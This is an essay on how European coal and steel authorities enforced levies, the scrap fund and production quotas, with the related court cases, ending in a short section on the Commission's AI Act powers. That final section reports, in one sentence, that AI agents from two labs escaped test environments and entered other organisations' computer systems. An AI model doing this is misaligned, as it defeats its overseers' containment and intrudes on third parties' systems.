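Firm A pays the $125,000 that firm B saves. *Opinion of Mr Lagrange* (Lagrange, 1960) pointed out that the fund could make neither a profit nor a loss. Any reduction in one firm's contribution therefore automatically increased everyone else's. For the general levy on production, by contrast, the High Authority fixed the rate in advance, so a firm that understated its output cost the High Authority money but did not raise its competitors' bills.

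Cheating saved a firm more money in a larger scheme. With 100 firms of this size and the same share of imports, firm B would save almost $199,000 by leaving out the same 40,000 tonnes. Each of the other 99 firms would pay only about $2,000 more, so it would have little reason to notice.

The scheme also encouraged firms to use more scrap. In the example, a firm that imported an extra tonne paid $60 for it, got $20 back and owed a $5 contribution, so the tonne cost it $45. The High Authority acknowledged this defect in the case that led to the Court of Justice's *Judgment of 21. 6. 1958* (1958). It had first used the fund to pay bonuses to firms that replaced scrap with pig iron. Then, in January 1957, it added a supplementary rate for firms that used more scrap than they had in an earlier reference period, which each firm could choose within limits.

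Belgian steelmakers objected that this rewarded firms that had wasted scrap in the past. Firms that had already economised had a low reference figure, and new firms had none. The Belgians thought letting the price of scrap rise somewhat would have been more logical. The Court accepted that Article 53 allowed financial arrangements of this general kind, which it called "powerful and effective" even though they influenced the market only indirectly.

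### Meroni and the Brussels bodies

The High Authority left two private companies in Brussels to run the scheme. The Joint Bureau of Ferrous Scrap Consumers and the Imported Ferrous Scrap Equalisation Fund worked out the contribution rate and sent firms their bills. If their boards could not agree unanimously on certain measures, the High Authority decided. In Italy the two bodies acted through a representative called Campsider.

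Two Italian sister companies, both called Meroni, repeatedly failed to pay. In one case, the fund had itself assessed how much scrap the company had bought. On 24 October 1956 the High Authority adopted a decision against each company, ordering it to pay a sum. National authorities could enforce these decisions, and both companies asked the Court to annul them.

In *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*, Patrin (2021) reconstructed the arguments from the Court's case files. The companies complained that the orders did not explain how the High Authority had calculated the sums, and that the Brussels bodies had not supplied the underlying data in time. They also argued that the system discriminated against small firms and could put thousands of people out of work. A private association collected the Italian statistics, and Meroni objected that a group of large steel companies had founded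 it and filled its board. Patrin thinks Meroni may have greatly exaggerated the economic damage, but a small firm still had good reason to distrust a bill that its largest competitors had helped to calculate.

The High Authority answered that it had not given full reasons for the orders because it had delegated the work to the Brussels bodies and acted through them. The bigger problem was that it had delegated these powers without the conditions that applied to its own use of them. If the High Authority had set the contributions itself, it would have had to state its reasons and publish data, and firms could have asked the Court to review the result. Roemer, the Advocate General, thought it could delegate powers to a private body, but only if firms kept all the legal protection the treaty gave them.

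On 13 June 1958 the Court annulled both orders. It agreed with Roemer that the High Authority could not hand over its powers free of the conditions attached to them. It also set a limit that neither Roemer nor Meroni had proposed. The High Authority could delegate only "clearly defined executive powers", whose use the Court could review against objective criteria. An outside body with wide discretion could end up making economic policy, which would be "an actual transfer of responsibility".

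Under this rule, the High Authority could have asked a private company to multiply each firm's tonnage by a rate the High Authority had set, because anyone could check the calculation. It could not let the company make the policy choices behind the rate. The Court reasoned that the treaty protected firms by dividing power between particular institutions, and that a firm would lose this protection if a body outside the treaty made those choices.

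The ruling also made it easier to challenge the rules behind a payment order. The law report, *Meronie & Co., Industrie Metallurgiche, Società in Accomandita Semplice v. The High Authority* (1963), lists among the main points a firm's right to contest a general decision when it challenges an individual decision based on it. A firm that had not challenged the scrap rules when they appeared could therefore do so when the High Authority ordered it to pay.

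The Court had annulled only the orders against Meroni, but the High Authority applied the ruling much more widely. Less than six weeks later, on 24 July 1958, it adopted a new general decision, and later began to notify firms of the rates itself. The scheme ended on 31 October. Firms still owed contributions for the whole period since 1954, but could not yet be sure how much. Meroni and several others sued for damages over this uncertainty. According to the law report, *Meroni & Co and Others v. The High Authority* (1966), the Court required actual and ascertained damage, and distinguished official fault from the disadvantages inherent in any subsidy system.

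The limits on delegation outlasted the fund. Patrin found that the 1958 judgment got little attention until the 1990s, when the European Union was creating more agencies. The Commission then often cited it to keep executive work for itself. In 2012 the United Kingdom relied on it to challenge the European Securities and Markets Authority's powers to ban or restrict short-selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. The Court confirmed in 2014 that the Meroni limits applied to agencies but found that these powers were narrow enough to comply. Simoncini (2025) still treats compliance with the judgment as one of the conditions for any lawful delegation to an EU agency.

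### Scrap from sister companies

Some firms left scrap out of their declarations because they believed they owed nothing on it. A Swiss auditing firm that checked companies for the Joint Bureau found that several had not declared scrap from businesses in the same group, such as offcuts that a steelworks might receive from a workshop its parent company owned. They regarded this scrap as the group's own.

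The board of the Joint Bureau agreed unanimously to exempt two groups, Breda in Italy and Hoogovens in the Netherlands, but could not agree on a general rule. In October 1957 it asked the High Authority to decide. The High Authority replied in December that scrap was a firm's own only if it came from works that had the same company name. If the contribution was $5 a tonne, a firm that took 20,000 tonnes of scrap from a subsidiary would owe $100,000, while a single company that moved the same scrap between its own works would owe nothing.

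Several firms went to court, arguing among other things that the fund was supposed to control market prices and that scrap kept within a group never reached the market. Lagrange took this argument seriously, but by his later account the Court rejected the market approach in July 1959. An auditor could apply the High Authority's rule by checking a company's name, which was much easier than judging how closely two companies worked together.

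The Joint Bureau was unsure whether to collect the money while these cases continued. On 12 May 1958 it insisted that even firms with cases pending had to pay. Three weeks later its management told firms that the board preferred to wait. Another of Lagrange's opinions, reproduced by the legal publisher Sdu, includes both messages.

SNUPAT, a French firm that had to pay on scrap from the carmaker Renault, asked the High Authority to withdraw the exemptions for Breda and Hoogovens. It complained that its contribution was higher because the two groups paid nothing on their exempted scrap. Lagrange thought SNUPAT could bring this challenge because every exemption affected the other members' bills. A firm could therefore help to police the scheme if it learned how its competitors were treated and had enough at stake to sue.

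He also thought that the High Authority could charge firms retroactively for the whole life of the scheme. In his view, a taxpayer does not become exempt just because the authorities have not yet asked for the money. The argument over group scrap continued after two judgments had settled most of the principles. In an opinion of May 1962, Lagrange described the latest claims from holding companies as "a sort of rear-guard action".

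Another dispute was over which products counted as part of the steel industry. The French foundry company Pont-à-Mousson paid its contributions regularly until December 1956. In April 1957 it announced that it owed nothing on the scrap it used to make molten iron, which it poured straight into moulds for pipes and other castings. The treaty did not cover pipes, and the firm argued that the molten iron was only a passing stage in making them. Lagrange disagreed, because the treaty covered pig iron whether solid or liquid, and whether or not the firm sold it. If Pont-à-Mousson had been right, it would also have escaped the general levy and every other duty under the treaty.

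At first, a firm that disputed its bill had to stop paying, wait for an enforceable order and then challenge the order. Lagrange thought it unpleasant to make a firm break the rules just to get a ruling on its debt. In July 1959 the Court allowed firms to contest even the fund's provisional bills. This was fairer to honest firms, but it also let every firm sue earlier.

### San Michele and the electricity records

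After the scheme ended, the High Authority still had to establish how much scrap firms had used. In letters of 27 November 1961, it accused a group of Italian firms, including Acciaierie San Michele of Turin, of evading its checks. It also asked for declarations that documents were authentic and for the documents to be sent to Luxembourg. San Michele and others brought ten cases, which the Court of Justice decided together in its *Judgment of 14. 12. 1962* (1962).

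The firms had four main objections:

- They had not evaded supervision, so the letters were wrong to say they had.
- The High Authority could not make them supply declarations of authenticity, either their own or from a third party.
- Their use of electricity was not a reliable measure of how much scrap they had melted.
- The High Authority could not order them to produce documents in Luxembourg.

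Electricity use was a useful check because a firm could hide a scrap invoice more easily than its power consumption. If an electric furnace needed 700 kilowatt-hours to melt a tonne of scrap and used 42 million in a year, it must have melted about 60,000 tonnes. A firm that declared 40,000 would have to explain the difference. But an older furnace might need 900 kilowatt-hours a tonne, and would melt only about 46,700 tonnes with the same electricity. The firms therefore had a reasonable point if the High Authority relied on electricity alone, but electricity use was a much more convincing way to find declarations that needed a closer look.

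The High Authority's demand that firms produce documents in Luxembourg went further than its demand at Brescia, where inspectors had asked to see the books on the firm's premises. This spared the High Authority another visit, but firms had to part with their records or copy them, including papers that could be more than seven years old.

The conflict continued after the judgment. San Michele was also the lead applicant in nine more cases, which the Court of Justice decided a year later in its *Judgment of 16. 12. 1963* (1963). The High Authority imposed a financial penalty on San Michele under Article 47, which covers withholding information. San Michele challenged this decision before the Court too, but in 1964 the High Authority was still trying to collect the money, which it now had to do in Italy.

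### The Italian Constitutional Court

The High Authority relied on national procedures to collect money from firms. In Italy, San Michele had received a formal demand for payment, which comes before the seizure of property, and contested it in a Turin court. On 11 December 1964 that court asked the Italian Constitutional Court whether parts of the Treaty of Paris were compatible with the constitution.

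According to Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 98/1965* (1965), the Turin judges saw a possible conflict between the treaty and the Italian constitution. The constitution gave judicial power to ordinary judges, prohibited special courts and guaranteed citizens full protection against acts of the public administration. Under the treaty, however, only the Community's Court could review the High Authority's decisions or suspend their enforcement. They also thought the treaty limited San Michele's appeal to a single ground, misuse of powers.

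San Michele made much broader objections. Italy had approved the treaty by an ordinary law, and the firm argued that such a law could not override the constitution. It also objected that the High Authority made rules, enforced them and imposed very severe penalties, when these powers ought to be separate. The firm doubted the independence of the Community's judges because the governments had chosen them, and it complained that the distance to Luxembourg made going to court there unbearably expensive.

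The Italian government sided with the High Authority against San Michele, the Italian firm. It relied on Article 11 of the constitution, which allows Italy to accept limits on its sovereignty for the sake of peace and justice between nations. The government argued that if Italy could join the Coal and Steel Community, it could also let the Community exercise judicial powers that had effects in Italy. San Michele answered that Article 11 was meant for the United Nations and similar bodies, not for an economic organisation of a few European states.

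On 16 December 1965 the Constitutional Court rejected the challenge. It considered only the provisions that the Turin court had questioned, so it did not rule on most of San Michele's wider complaints. Its main reason was that the Community's legal order was separate from Italy's. The constitutional rules on Italian courts and administration did not apply to the High Authority, which was not part of the Italian state or subject to its sovereign power. Italian courts therefore could not review the High Authority's acts.

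The judges described access to a court as an inviolable human right, which the Italian constitution protected even against the Community. San Michele still had that right, because it could appeal to a Community court whose members had to be independent and impartial. The Turin court had also misread the treaty. Firms could allege only misuse of powers when they challenged general decisions, but a firm facing a financial penalty could ask for a full review. The reasoning suggests that the judges would have been less willing to accept a treaty that let an international body fine firms without any proper appeal.

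National courts also kept a small role in enforcement. In January 1965, as the Constitutional Court noted, the Community's Court had confirmed that national judges could check whether enforcement was carried out correctly. An Italian judge could presumably stop a bailiff who tried to seize another company's property, but he could not review whether San Michele had really withheld information, or suspend the payment order because it seemed too harsh.

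This was a clear legal victory for the High Authority, but it came just over a year after the Turin court's referral. Governments helped more than they hindered. They unanimously approved the compulsory scheme, and the Italian government defended the treaty against an Italian firm's challenge. The delay in San Michele's case came from litigation rather than from a ministry refusing to enforce the order. But because enforcement was national, a determined firm could still raise objections in national courts after going to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

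### Private auditors and missing records

While San Michele was fighting in Italy, the High Authority was calculating what other firms with incomplete records owed. On 7 April 1965 it adopted two decisions against Macchiorlatti Dalmas, which had earlier appealed against fines for price offences. One set the tonnage of scrap on which the firm owed contributions, and the other set the amount due. The Court of Justice's *Macchiorlati Dalmas & Figli SAS v High Authority of the ECSC* (1966) shows how the High Authority reconstructed the firm's purchases.

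Inspectors had found invoices for scrap covering April 1954 to January 1957. For the remaining period, up to November 1958, the High Authority used the firm's sales of finished goods to calculate how much scrap it would have needed to make the steel in them. It then compared the results with the firm's electricity consumption. The firm said that some of these goods, such as railway spikes, were outside the treaty. The Court said this did not matter because the firm had made the steel itself and the contribution was charged on the scrap that went into the steel.

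The firm also wanted deductions for scrap from its own works, but had not given the High Authority the figures, so the High Authority used an estimate. The Court accepted the estimate. It also held that, until the disputes were over, the firm should have kept all the documents it needed to disprove the calculations. Contributions had been controversial from the beginning, so in effect this meant keeping scrap records for more than a decade.

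In 1961 a private auditing company, Fidital, carried out checks at Macchiorlatti Dalmas. The firm argued that the High Authority had not authorised the checks and could not use the results. On 22 March 1966 the Court rejected this argument. It found that the High Authority had agreed to the checks, and that it used its own powers, and did not delegate them, when it relied on information that private auditors had collected on its responsibility.

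The distinction from Meroni is sensible. Fidital counted tonnes and the High Authority decided what the firm owed, whereas the Brussels bodies had made choices that affected what the whole industry paid. But auditors also have to use judgment, for instance in deciding whether an ambiguous invoice is for scrap or for transport, and the ruling gave firms only limited protection against their mistakes. A firm could not contest how the High Authority had selected the auditors, only their results, which stood until the firm proved them wrong.

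The Court also interpreted the High Authority's duty to share information narrowly. Firms needed to know the contribution rate and the equalisation price to set their selling prices, but they had no right to the other figures behind the calculation. A general decision did not have to give all the results of the checks in detail. Meroni had won in 1958 partly because the High Authority had not explained its bill. By 1966, a firm could get an explanation of its own tonnage but could not check much of the fund's wider calculation.

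### Fraud and the last bills

A firm could also cheat by claiming too much from the fund. In the example with two firms, someone who passed off 10,000 tonnes of local scrap as imported could collect $200,000, raising the fund's total cost to $1.2 million and the contribution from $5 to $6 a tonne. Correct declarations of tonnage would not prevent this, because the fraud would be about where the scrap came from.

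The fund made payments to fraudsters. In its 1966 judgment, more than seven years after the scheme closed, the Court of Justice explained that nobody could determine the total amount, or how much of it the High Authority might recover, until the investigations were complete. In the meantime, honest firms could not use the frauds to dispute their provisional bills, even though they might have been paying for the fraud.

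Some businesses blamed the High Authority. One of them, Worms, sued over alleged boycotts by the Joint Bureau and Dutch scrap dealers, and complained that the High Authority had failed to act on the scrap frauds, according to the outline of the judgment on the Swedish legal website lagen.nu. *Opinion of Mr advocate-general M. Lagrange* (Lagrange, 1963) records that SNUPAT's successor, Aciéries du Temple, also claimed damages for the way the High Authority had handled the scheme.

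The High Authority did not adopt rules for the final accounts until 15 December 1965, the day before the Constitutional Court ruled on San Michele. These rules changed the criteria for calculating contributions, so the High Authority had to reconsider bills it had issued only months earlier. Macchiorlatti Dalmas argued that the change left its bill without a legal basis. The Court of Justice replied that the bill had been provisional and that the High Authority would correct it if necessary.

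San Michele was in liquidation by March 1967, when the Court ruled on another of its claims. According to the summary of *Acciaierie San Michele SpA (in liquidation) v High Authority of the ECSC*, uncertainty about the rate was a normal disadvantage of the scheme and gave the firm no right to compensation, even if the amount for a single period later rose considerably. A firm therefore had to set its steel prices in the 1950s without knowing what its scrap would finally cost, and bear the loss if it guessed wrong.

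The Commission inherited the unfinished accounts in July 1967. In the Court of Justice's *Judgment of 8. 2. 1968* (1968), Mandelli, an Italian firm, was still disputing the method the High Authority had used to assess its tonnage. On 9 October 1969, almost eleven years after the scheme ended, the Commission ordered the Roman steelmaker FERAM to pay supplementary contributions. According to the case report on BAILII, FERAM asked the Court to annul the order and award it damages.

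## Production quotas: refused by governments in 1959, imposed from 1980

All six governments had approved the scrap fund, but in May 1959 the Council refused the High Authority's request to limit each mining firm's coal production, although unsold coal was piling up at the pits. In 1980 the Commission asked for the same power over steel firms, and the governments agreed. The Commission ran a quota system until 1988 and fined firms for each tonne they produced above their limits.

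### What Article 58 allowed

Article 58 of the Treaty of Paris let the High Authority impose production quotas on firms when demand fell. It first had to conclude that the Community faced a manifest crisis and that indirect measures would not be enough, then consult the Consultative Committee and obtain the Council's consent. It had to set the quotas "on an equitable basis" after studying the market with firms and their associations.

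A firm that exceeded its quota could be fined up to the value of the excess, and so could lose all its revenue from the extra steel.

Under the Council's original voting rules, at least one large producing country had to agree to quotas, and only West Germany and France qualified. If both refused, the High Authority could not impose quotas even if the other four governments supported them.

### The coal vote of May 1959

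Stocks of coal at the pits rose from 7 million tonnes in 1957 to 22 million in 1958, about a tenth of what the Community's mines had produced in 1952. Belgium and West Germany had the worst problems. At first the High Authority made general recommendations to governments on production, terms of sale, consumption and imports. On 11 May 1959 it sent the Council a plan that would have set a production ceiling for every coal firm.

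The governments wanted different things. Time's *Western Europe Old Habits* reported that Belgium was desperate for the High Authority to act, although it had largely ignored the Authority's pleas to modernise its mines and close the weakest. Erhard, still West Germany's economics minister, opposed quotas and preferred to protect German coal with higher taxes on other fuels and a tariff on imports from outside the Community, including $4.76 a ton on American coal. Italy and Luxembourg wanted to go on buying cheap American coal. The French hinted they might disobey an order to cut production, because it would help Belgium by "exporting unemployment into France". The French mines belonged to the state, so any fine for disobeying would in effect have been a fine on the French government.

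The Council rejected the plan on 14 May. CVCE explains that France did not want the same measures for every country because their economies were at different points in the cycle, and that West Germany feared a move to central control. It also says that all six governments opposed direct intervention by the High Authority, but Alter and Steinberg write that Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands wanted the Community's help. Laybourn's (1959) report in Le Monde, *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan*, fits their version better. The three smaller countries could not have saved the plan anyway, because both large producers opposed it.

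The governments agreed on temporary aid for Belgium instead. The French text of Le Monde's report (reproduced in CVCE 1997) adds that the High Authority still believed only Community measures could solve the problem, and reserved the right to ask again if the coal market did not improve over the summer. Belgium was meanwhile closing pits, and in March 1960 workers from its industrial regions marched against the closures, according to CVCE's *The coal crisis*. Quotas would have spread some of the reduction to French and German mines, which those two governments wanted to avoid.

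Coal firms never had the chance to obey or defy a quota in 1959.

### Why governments agreed in 1980

The steel industry went into a deep slump in 1974. Alter and Steinberg report that within a year steel prices inside the Community had fallen by 40% and export prices by 50%. France asked for a declaration of manifest crisis in 1975, but other governments were not ready for one. The Commission at first monitored the market and recommended prices. In 1977 Étienne Davignon, the commissioner responsible for industry, introduced a plan that combined minimum prices with output cuts. The Commission negotiated these cuts with Eurofer, an association the large steel producers had formed the year before.

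Some firms, particularly the small steelmakers around Brescia, would not cooperate. They gave customers rebates or delivered more steel than ordered, supposedly by accident. The Commission fined about twenty firms in 1978 and 1979 for breaking price rules, but it had no compulsory limits on output to enforce.

In the summer of 1980 demand fell quickly and prices slumped. Norman Tebbit, the industry minister who represented Britain in the negotiations, told MPs that steel producers had lost confidence in each other, so the Commission declared a manifest crisis and introduced compulsory quotas with the Council's unanimous consent (Hansard, 1981). The Commission's Decision 2794/80 of 31 October covered most steel products, initially for nine months.

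Alter and Steinberg give four reasons why governments accepted in the 1980s what they had rejected before:

- They agreed that demand for steel would not recover and that the Community had to reduce its capacity permanently.
- They had spent heavily on national rescues that failed, and could now blame officials in Brussels for the closures.
- The United States was accusing European firms of dumping steel, and the Commission already represented the Community in trade talks.
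- The treaty would expire in 2002, so any extra power they gave the Commission would end with it.

The failure of national rescues seems the most convincing explanation. Tebbit said that Britain had just spent £660 million covering one year's losses at the state-owned British Steel Corporation. The treaty's expiry is a less persuasive explanation, because it was more than twenty years away and few ministers could have expected to still be in office then.

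Governments still preferred voluntary cuts. Producers spent the spring of 1981 trying to negotiate them, and reached agreement on heavy plates and heavy sections. They failed for hot-rolled coil, which made up about half of the Community's output, because one German firm refused to reduce production enough. Tebbit did not name the firm, but it was probably Klöckner, which was soon in open conflict with the Commission. The Council agreed on 4 June to renew compulsory quotas for coil for a year. It later added reinforcing bars and merchant bars, two products where small independent firms held too much of the market for a voluntary agreement to work.

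Only West Germany's government opposed compulsory quotas in 1981. It accepted them in return for rules to phase out subsidies, since German firms were competing with steelmakers that other governments kept in business. Under the rules the ministers agreed in June, most subsidies had to be linked to a net reduction in capacity, and governments had to end almost all payments contrary to the treaty by the end of 1985.

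The ministers also extended the Commission's powers to steel dealers. The treaty's price rules did not cover dealers, who could undermine a price increase by giving secret discounts. The Commission used Article 95, which dealt with situations the treaty had not foreseen, to make larger dealers publish their prices and accept inspections. This decision was to last only a year, after which each government had to apply similar rules through national law.

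### How a firm's quota worked

The Commission gave each firm a quota every quarter for each group of products. It started with the firm's "reference production", based on its output in an earlier period, and reduced this by a percentage that depended on how far demand had fallen. A firm with a reference production of 100,000 tonnes and a 20% reduction would get a quota of 80,000 tonnes. The firm could exceed this by up to 3%, to 82,400 tonnes, without a fine. If it produced less than its quota, it could carry part of the difference into the next quarter.

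Any formula based on past output favours some firms over others. The British Steel Corporation had lost production to strikes during the reference period used in 1981, so Tebbit wanted other producers to compensate it. A firm that had recently built a mill was also at a disadvantage, because its past production was low relative to its new capacity. The Italian mill at Bagnoli had this problem after the Commission stopped adjusting quotas for new plants.

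A firm in exceptional difficulties could ask for a larger quota, and firms could transfer quotas to each other. Under the 1983 rules, a firm had to notify the Commission before a transfer, according to the summary of the European Court of Justice's *Cockerill-Sambre v Commission* (1987). The Commission published totals for each product but kept individual quotas confidential, according to Hansard's *Steel production quotas*. A steelmaker could therefore see how much the whole Community was allowed to make, but could not easily check whether the Commission had treated its competitors more generously.

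A dispute over the quota of Thyssen, a large German producer, shows how quotas were calculated in practice. The European Court of Justice's *Thyssen v Commission* (1983) gives the figures for hot-rolled strip in the last quarter of 1980.

| Last quarter of 1980 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Quota notified on 3 November | 1,159,701 |
| Corrected quota notified on 17 December | 1,227,736 |
| 3% margin on the corrected quota | 36,832 |
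| Most that Thyssen could produce without a fine | 1,264,568 |
| What it actually produced | 1,251,895 |

Thyssen stayed within its limit for that quarter but went over the next quarter's limit by 3,851 tonnes. The fine was 75 ECU a tonne, or 288,825 ECU in total. (The ECU, or European currency unit, was worth about 61 pence in early 1983.) The excess was about 0.3% of the 1.25 million tonnes of the same products that the firm had made in the previous quarter.

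Thyssen blamed the Commission's mistake. It had pointed out the error on 11 November but received the correction only two weeks before the end of the year, too late to use all of the extra tonnage. It wanted to treat the increase of 68,035 tonnes, plus 3%, as a separate quota. It would then have had about 12,000 tonnes left over and could have carried half into 1981, more than enough to cover the excess. The Commission replied that there was only one quota, the corrected one, and that Thyssen had used all of it. The 12,673 tonnes it had not produced were part of the 3% margin, which a firm could not carry forward.

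Thyssen also argued that there was no crisis in the product concerned. It had sold the extra strip to a firm that made electrical sheet, for which demand was steady. The Commission answered that it had to judge whether there was a manifest crisis across the whole steel market. If it limited only the products hard to sell, firms that specialised in other products would escape any sacrifice. This was a reasonable way to share the burden, but it meant restricting some steel that customers wanted.

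### Inspectors in the works and a fine for every tonne

The Commission could check firms' output itself instead of relying on their reports. From the end of 1980, its inspectors were continually present at an Italian firm's three works, at Casto, Sarezzo and Settimo, and at other firms' plants. Reischl (1983), in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Reischl*, describes how they checked the Italian firm's output for the first quarter of 1981 and found that it exceeded the quota plus the permitted margin by 5,488 tonnes. The firm was fined 411,600 ECU, an amount that a later British list of penalties records for Lucchini, which identifies the firm.

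Lucchini had itself reported the excess on 7 April 1981. It explained that it had modified its rolling mill at Casto, and that the mill had reached full speed much sooner than its engineers expected. Average daily output rose from 330 tonnes in the last week of February to 667 in the third week of March. Lucchini said it could not stop the mill during its trials, and that agreements with the unions prevented it from closing its other works for longer.

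Reischl was unconvinced, because by the second week of March the firm could see what was happening at Casto and could have slowed its two other plants. Instead, output at both rose by about half between February and March. He gave Lucchini no credit for reporting itself, because the inspectors would have found the excess anyway.

The standard fine was 75 ECU a tonne for ordinary steel and 150 for special steel. Lucchini objected that Article 58 set only a maximum and that the Commission had to consider each case on its merits. Reischl thought a standard rate was lawful, since firms might otherwise hope to negotiate their fines down to a trivial sum. But he rejected the Commission's claim that a firm's fault was irrelevant. He suggested that the Court reduce the fine because Lucchini had produced less in the following quarter, possibly to compensate. He opposed letting firms do this routinely,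 because the Commission could not plan each quarter's supply if firms chose when to cut back.

The rate could rise if a firm exceeded its quota by more than 10% or had done so before. The Commission could also take account of a firm's finances. It charged San Carlo, another Italian producer, only 82.5 ECU a tonne because the firm was in a poor financial position, even though it was more than 10% over its quota. This may have been humane, but it made overproduction cheaper for the firms most likely to need the money.

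Even the normal rate might not deter a firm with low running costs. If steel sold for 300 ECU a tonne and materials, energy and other extra costs were 200, the firm made 100 on each additional tonne before the fine and 25 after a fine of 75. Article 58 would have allowed a fine of up to 300, more than enough to remove the profit, but the Commission's normal rate did not depend on how much a firm gained from an extra tonne.

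Fines also came slowly. The Commission first wrote to Lucchini about a penalty in January 1982 and imposed one in June, more than 14 months after the quarter ended.

### Klöckner's resistance

By February 1983 the Commission had fined 18 firms for overproduction. Hansard (1983) lists fines totalling almost 45.6 million ECU, of which Klöckner-Werke, a German steelmaker, owed 73%. The last column of the table converts the fines into tonnes of overproduction at the standard rate, but this is only a rough guide because some firms paid a different rate.

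| Firm | Country | Fines (million ECU) | Excess at 75 ECU a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klöckner | West Germany | 33.37 | 445,000 tonnes |
| Finsider | Italy | 3.92 | 52,000 tonnes |
| Estel | Netherlands | 3.66 | 49,000 tonnes |
| Krupp | West Germany | 0.72 | 10,000 tonnes |
| Usinor | France | 0.64 | 9,000 tonnes |
| Busseni | Italy | 0.51 | 7,000 tonnes |
| 12 other firms | Various | 2.74 | 37,000 tonnes |

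Klöckner exceeded its quota by several hundred thousand tonnes, which suggests that it decided to keep its mills running and accept the fines. Thyssen and Lucchini, by contrast, could plausibly blame an accident or a late correction.

A motion in the Bremische Bürgerschaft, Bremen's state parliament, supported Klöckner, arguing that its Bremen works was already competitive in costs and product range. The motion called the quotas unequal and unjustified, and warned that they would force Klöckner to cut capacity and several thousand jobs. It called on the federal economics minister to take up the case with the Commission. The criticism was serious, because a quota based on past output can hold back an efficient works while a subsidised competitor survives.

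Klöckner made similar complaints to the European Court of Justice in *Klöckner-Werke v Commission* (1982). It argued that the Council had not properly consented to the quotas and that the Commission should have guaranteed each firm a minimum level of activity. It also objected to restrictions on its exports and to the Commission's failure to allow for its competitors' unlawful subsidies.

Klöckner sought higher quotas on the ground that it faced exceptional difficulties, but the Commission refused on 19 October 1981. Nine days later it fined the company for exceeding its quotas. Klöckner challenged both decisions in *Klöckner-Werke v Commission*, which the European Court of Justice decided in May 1983. The company claimed that the Commission had underestimated its capacity and had broken a promise not to fine it. Thyssen claimed that it had received a similar promise at a meeting in November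 1980. The Commission denied that its officials had promised Thyssen anything and argued that such a promise would have been invalid, because its own rules required a fine. If officials did reassure firms informally, they made the system harder to enforce.

None of these arguments overturned the quotas. By December 1983, in another European Court of Justice case, *Klöckner-Werke v Commission*, the company's only argument was that it had acted out of necessity.

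Hansard's figures are for fines imposed and do not show how much money the Commission received. Klöckner owed almost three quarters of the total, so the amount collected depended mostly on whether it paid. The Commission reached some accommodation with the company, since the title of a report by Davignon, *Vereinbarung über die Zahlung von Bussgeldern durch die KLÖCKNER-WERKE AG*, refers to an agreement on the payment of its fines. To collect the fines by compulsion, the Commission would have had to ask the German authorities to seize money from a large employer during a steel crisis, so both sides had good reason to negotiate.

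### How the quotas ended

The quotas limited output, but the industry also had to close plants before it could manage without them. Between 1980 and 1981, Italian crude steel production fell by 6.6% while capacity rose by 1% (Hansard, 1982). Governments later agreed to specific closures. In July 1983 a minister told the British Parliament that every member state had committed itself to substantial cuts, the largest of them 6.8 million tonnes, and that any state that failed to make them would face "penalties on the quotas" (Hansard, 1983). The Commission could therefore use its power over firms to put pressure on their governments.

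Alter and Steinberg date the end of most intervention to 1986, but according to The Independent, the quotas lasted until mid-1988. Several of the reasons for them had weakened by then. Governments had closed many of the large integrated works, and the deadline for most subsidies had passed. Steel demand was also much stronger, which made it hard to argue that the Community still faced a manifest crisis.

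Some producers continued to restrain competition without the Commission's authority. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 18 July 1990* (1990) found that makers of stainless steel had arranged their own quotas and coordinated prices between 1986 and 1988. The Commission had helped to create the habits it later punished, because it had spent years encouraging steel firms to discuss output with each other through Eurofer.

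### Was the Community a "paper tiger"?

Alter and Steinberg argue that the Community was mainly a "paper tiger" because governments did not want a genuine common market in coal and steel. The Community's founders had feared a shortage that would give West Germany power over its neighbours. The shortage never became serious, partly because cheap American coal was available. Governments then preferred to protect their own industries. France gave its steel firms cheap loans and controlled steel prices, West Germany helped its firms through the tax system, and Italy invested public money in new works. Firms were content to avoid competition by selling mainly at home.

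Alter and Steinberg argue that the High Authority's formal powers mattered little because governments would not let it use them against national interests. The 1959 vote is their best evidence. The High Authority had identified a crisis, prepared a plan and asked for a power that the treaty provided for such a crisis, and the governments of the two largest producers stopped it. An earlier version of their study says the Community's tools were "barely used until the 1980s". That is a fair description of Article 58, but it goes too far for the tools as a whole, since the High Authority had taxed firms every month from 1953 and spent years enforcing the scrap scheme.

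They also doubt that declaring a manifest crisis in the 1980s changed much, because firms kept breaking the rules and governments kept rescuing them. They cite the economist Kent Jones, who thought that firms stopped cheating on prices only when raw material costs rose and they no longer gained by undercutting the official prices.

The record on quotas is better than this suggests. Leaving out Klöckner, the fines up to February 1983 correspond to about 160,000 tonnes of excess production over five quarters, while the Community's quota for hot-rolled plate alone was 3.7 million tonnes in one quarter of 1983. More cases were still in progress, and inspectors may have missed some of the excess. Weak demand also helped keep production down, although Reischl noted that firms were complaining about their quotas and would naturally try to use them in full. But the Commission had enough power to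 keep inspectors in steelworks across the Community, and to fine Thyssen for a few thousand tonnes of excess and the state-owned Finsider almost 4 million ECU.

Klöckner's case shows that a large firm could still defy the Commission for several quarters if it was willing to risk the fines. But Klöckner ended up contesting a debt of more than 33 million ECU and needed an agreement on how to pay it.

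Alter and Steinberg are more convincing when they call the Community a "framework of convenience", which governments used when enough of them wanted a common response. Governments still controlled whether quotas existed at all, even after the Commission's success in the 1980s. When steel went into recession again in the early 1990s, firms in Italy, Spain, Portugal and eastern Germany asked the Commission to intervene. It still had Article 58 and several years' experience of running quotas, but most governments now favoured free markets and refused.

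## The European Commission's direct powers over AI companies

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the High Authority's successor, has had direct powers over AI labs. It can demand documents from any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the European Union, test the model, and order the company to correct or withdraw it. It can also fine a company that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The first serious test of these powers involves Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents got out of test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems.

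The Commission's powers over AI companies come from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026. The Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that binds companies without national laws to implement it. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the Act with the OECD and UNESCO recommendations on AI, which address governments and are not binding.

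Unlike the Treaty of Paris, the AI Act is an ordinary law, so national ministers and the European Parliament can amend it without a new treaty. That makes the Commission's powers easier to extend or remove.

### Which models the Act covers

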